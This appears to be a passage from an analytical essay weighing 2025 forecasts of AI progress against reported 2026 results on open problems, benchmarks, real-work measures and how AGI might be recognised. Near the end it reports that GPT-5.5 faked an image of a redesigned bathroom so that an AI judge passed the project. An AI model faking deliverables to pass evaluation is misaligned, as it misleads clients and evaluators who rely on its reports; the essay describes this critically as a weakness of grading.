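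Open problems in mathematics and physics give a cleaner comparison with the best humans, because everyone who tried them before had failed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-open mathematical problems. Anthropic's latest models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. They also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this result demonstrates speed and care rather than discovery.

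AI has contributed something to the open problems that the experts who worked on them before could not. That doesn't make it better than them at all of mathematics or physics, which also include choosing good questions and building theories that others can use. We are also more likely to hear about successes than failures, so a list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the same models attempted. But the solutions are evidence against any general claim that human experts are already close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor made that claim only about areas such as forecasting and persuasion, and a solved physics problem is not evidence about those areas.

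### What the two camps expected in 2025

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the forecasters wrote in Asterisk that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI might match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the launch reports of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought this might extend even to ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark made to test for general intelligence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the maths benchmark FrontierMath. On these two tests, the two camps' expectation turned out to be cautious. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

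Both camps also said that at the end of 2029 AI might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website. That still looks reasonable. GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and organise a calendar, but it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, and took about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 per cent and taken about 75 minutes. There are three years left, and the camps disagree about how soon after that developers will fix such flaws. The forecasters expect it within about ten years and perhaps within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

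Reliability matters as well as the average score. A model with an independent 3 per cent chance of error on each step would complete a five-step errand without a mistake about 86 per cent of the time. An analyst who misreads one chart in thirty may still be very useful, but the same error rate would be dangerous in a surgeon reading scans. Both camps expected AI to be useful where a person can reasonably check its work, but thought that in 2029 it might still be unusable where failures are intolerable.

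Recent results challenge their expectation about science the most. They agreed that in early 2029 AIs would not be able to discover new science independently. More than two years before that date, Anthropic's models have already solved open problems about black holes, and GPT-6 Astra has helped with open problems in mathematics. Someone could reply that helping is not the same as discovering independently, or that science means learning about the physical world, which takes experiments. The black-hole problems are probably closer to mathematics than to laboratory work. Anthropic's models also designed three working electronic devices from scratch, but that is engineering rather than scientific discovery.

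If the expectation fails, both camps will have been wrong, though the forecasters only barely shared it. At the time, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland), so AI that made discoveries by 2029 would not have surprised them much. Narayanan can fairly reply that he had exempted purely computational problems from his scepticism, but that defence makes the exemption look broader than it did when he made it.

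### Do benchmarks predict real work?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to benchmarks is their poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what people think they do. An AI might fix isolated software bugs better than any programmer and still be unable to do a programmer's job, which includes working out what the client wants and which bugs matter. The forecasters agree that benchmark performance differs from job performance, but they think the gap is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and they treat some benchmarks of AI research tasks as important evidence.

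The evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the size of the gap between benchmark scores and real work at any given time. GPT-6 Astra has nearly perfect scores on some of the hardest benchmarks, but couldn't produce work that Epoch AI would accept from its own employees. Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap: benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train for them, and their designers often base the difficulty on what earlier AIs could do instead of what people can do.

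However, the best result on the Remote Labor Index, which measures real work, rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Scores on real work should have stayed low while benchmark scores rose if the two were unrelated. Epoch AI had to remove one of its own tasks, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. High benchmark scores seem to be a poor guide to what AI can do at work today but a better guide to the direction of change. The Remote Labor Index is also a benchmark, and it could become less valid if developers start to train for projects like the ones it contains.

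### Whether anyone could tell

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in *AGI is not a milestone* that people might not recognise AGI even after it arrives. The reception of Fable 5.2 somewhat supports this. Mollick (2026) defined AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. In the same month, Hong found that it fell short of the standard of an employee at Epoch AI.

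These verdicts don't conflict, because Mollick asked about most tasks and Hong asked whether the work was good enough to use without correction. Careful people can disagree about whether the same model is AGI because they use different standards, which is a good reason to be sceptical when a company announces that it has built AGI. But the question can still have an answer under a particular definition, and by Kokotajlo's, current systems are clearly not superintelligent. One important task at which a system loses is enough to show that it isn't a superintelligence.

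Showing that a system has passed would be much harder, since nobody can test every important task. The AI Futures Project's later requirement of 95 per cent of remote jobs is easier to check because it allows sampling. Suppose testers picked 59 remote workers at random and gave the AI each of their jobs. If it could do only 95 per cent of such jobs, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 59 tests. Passing them all would therefore be good evidence that it could do more than 95 per cent. Each test would be a large project, with months of work to grade, but governments fund larger drug trials.

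Grading may be the weakest part of the task-based definition. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI to judge freelance work, the AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake its picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model, which human evaluators can still do. As AI becomes better than human evaluators at the work itself, the evaluators will find it harder to tell which of two excellent designs is better, or to notice a subtle fake.

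That problem is less serious for tasks whose results can eventually be checked. People can see whether a bridge stands or a forecast comes true, and a computer can check a formal proof that no human could have found. For novels, legal strategies and economic policies, people might argue for years about whether the AI had done better. Economists similarly often need months to agree that a recession has begun, and they sometimes revise the date later, but nobody concludes that recessions don't exist or aren't worth preparing for.
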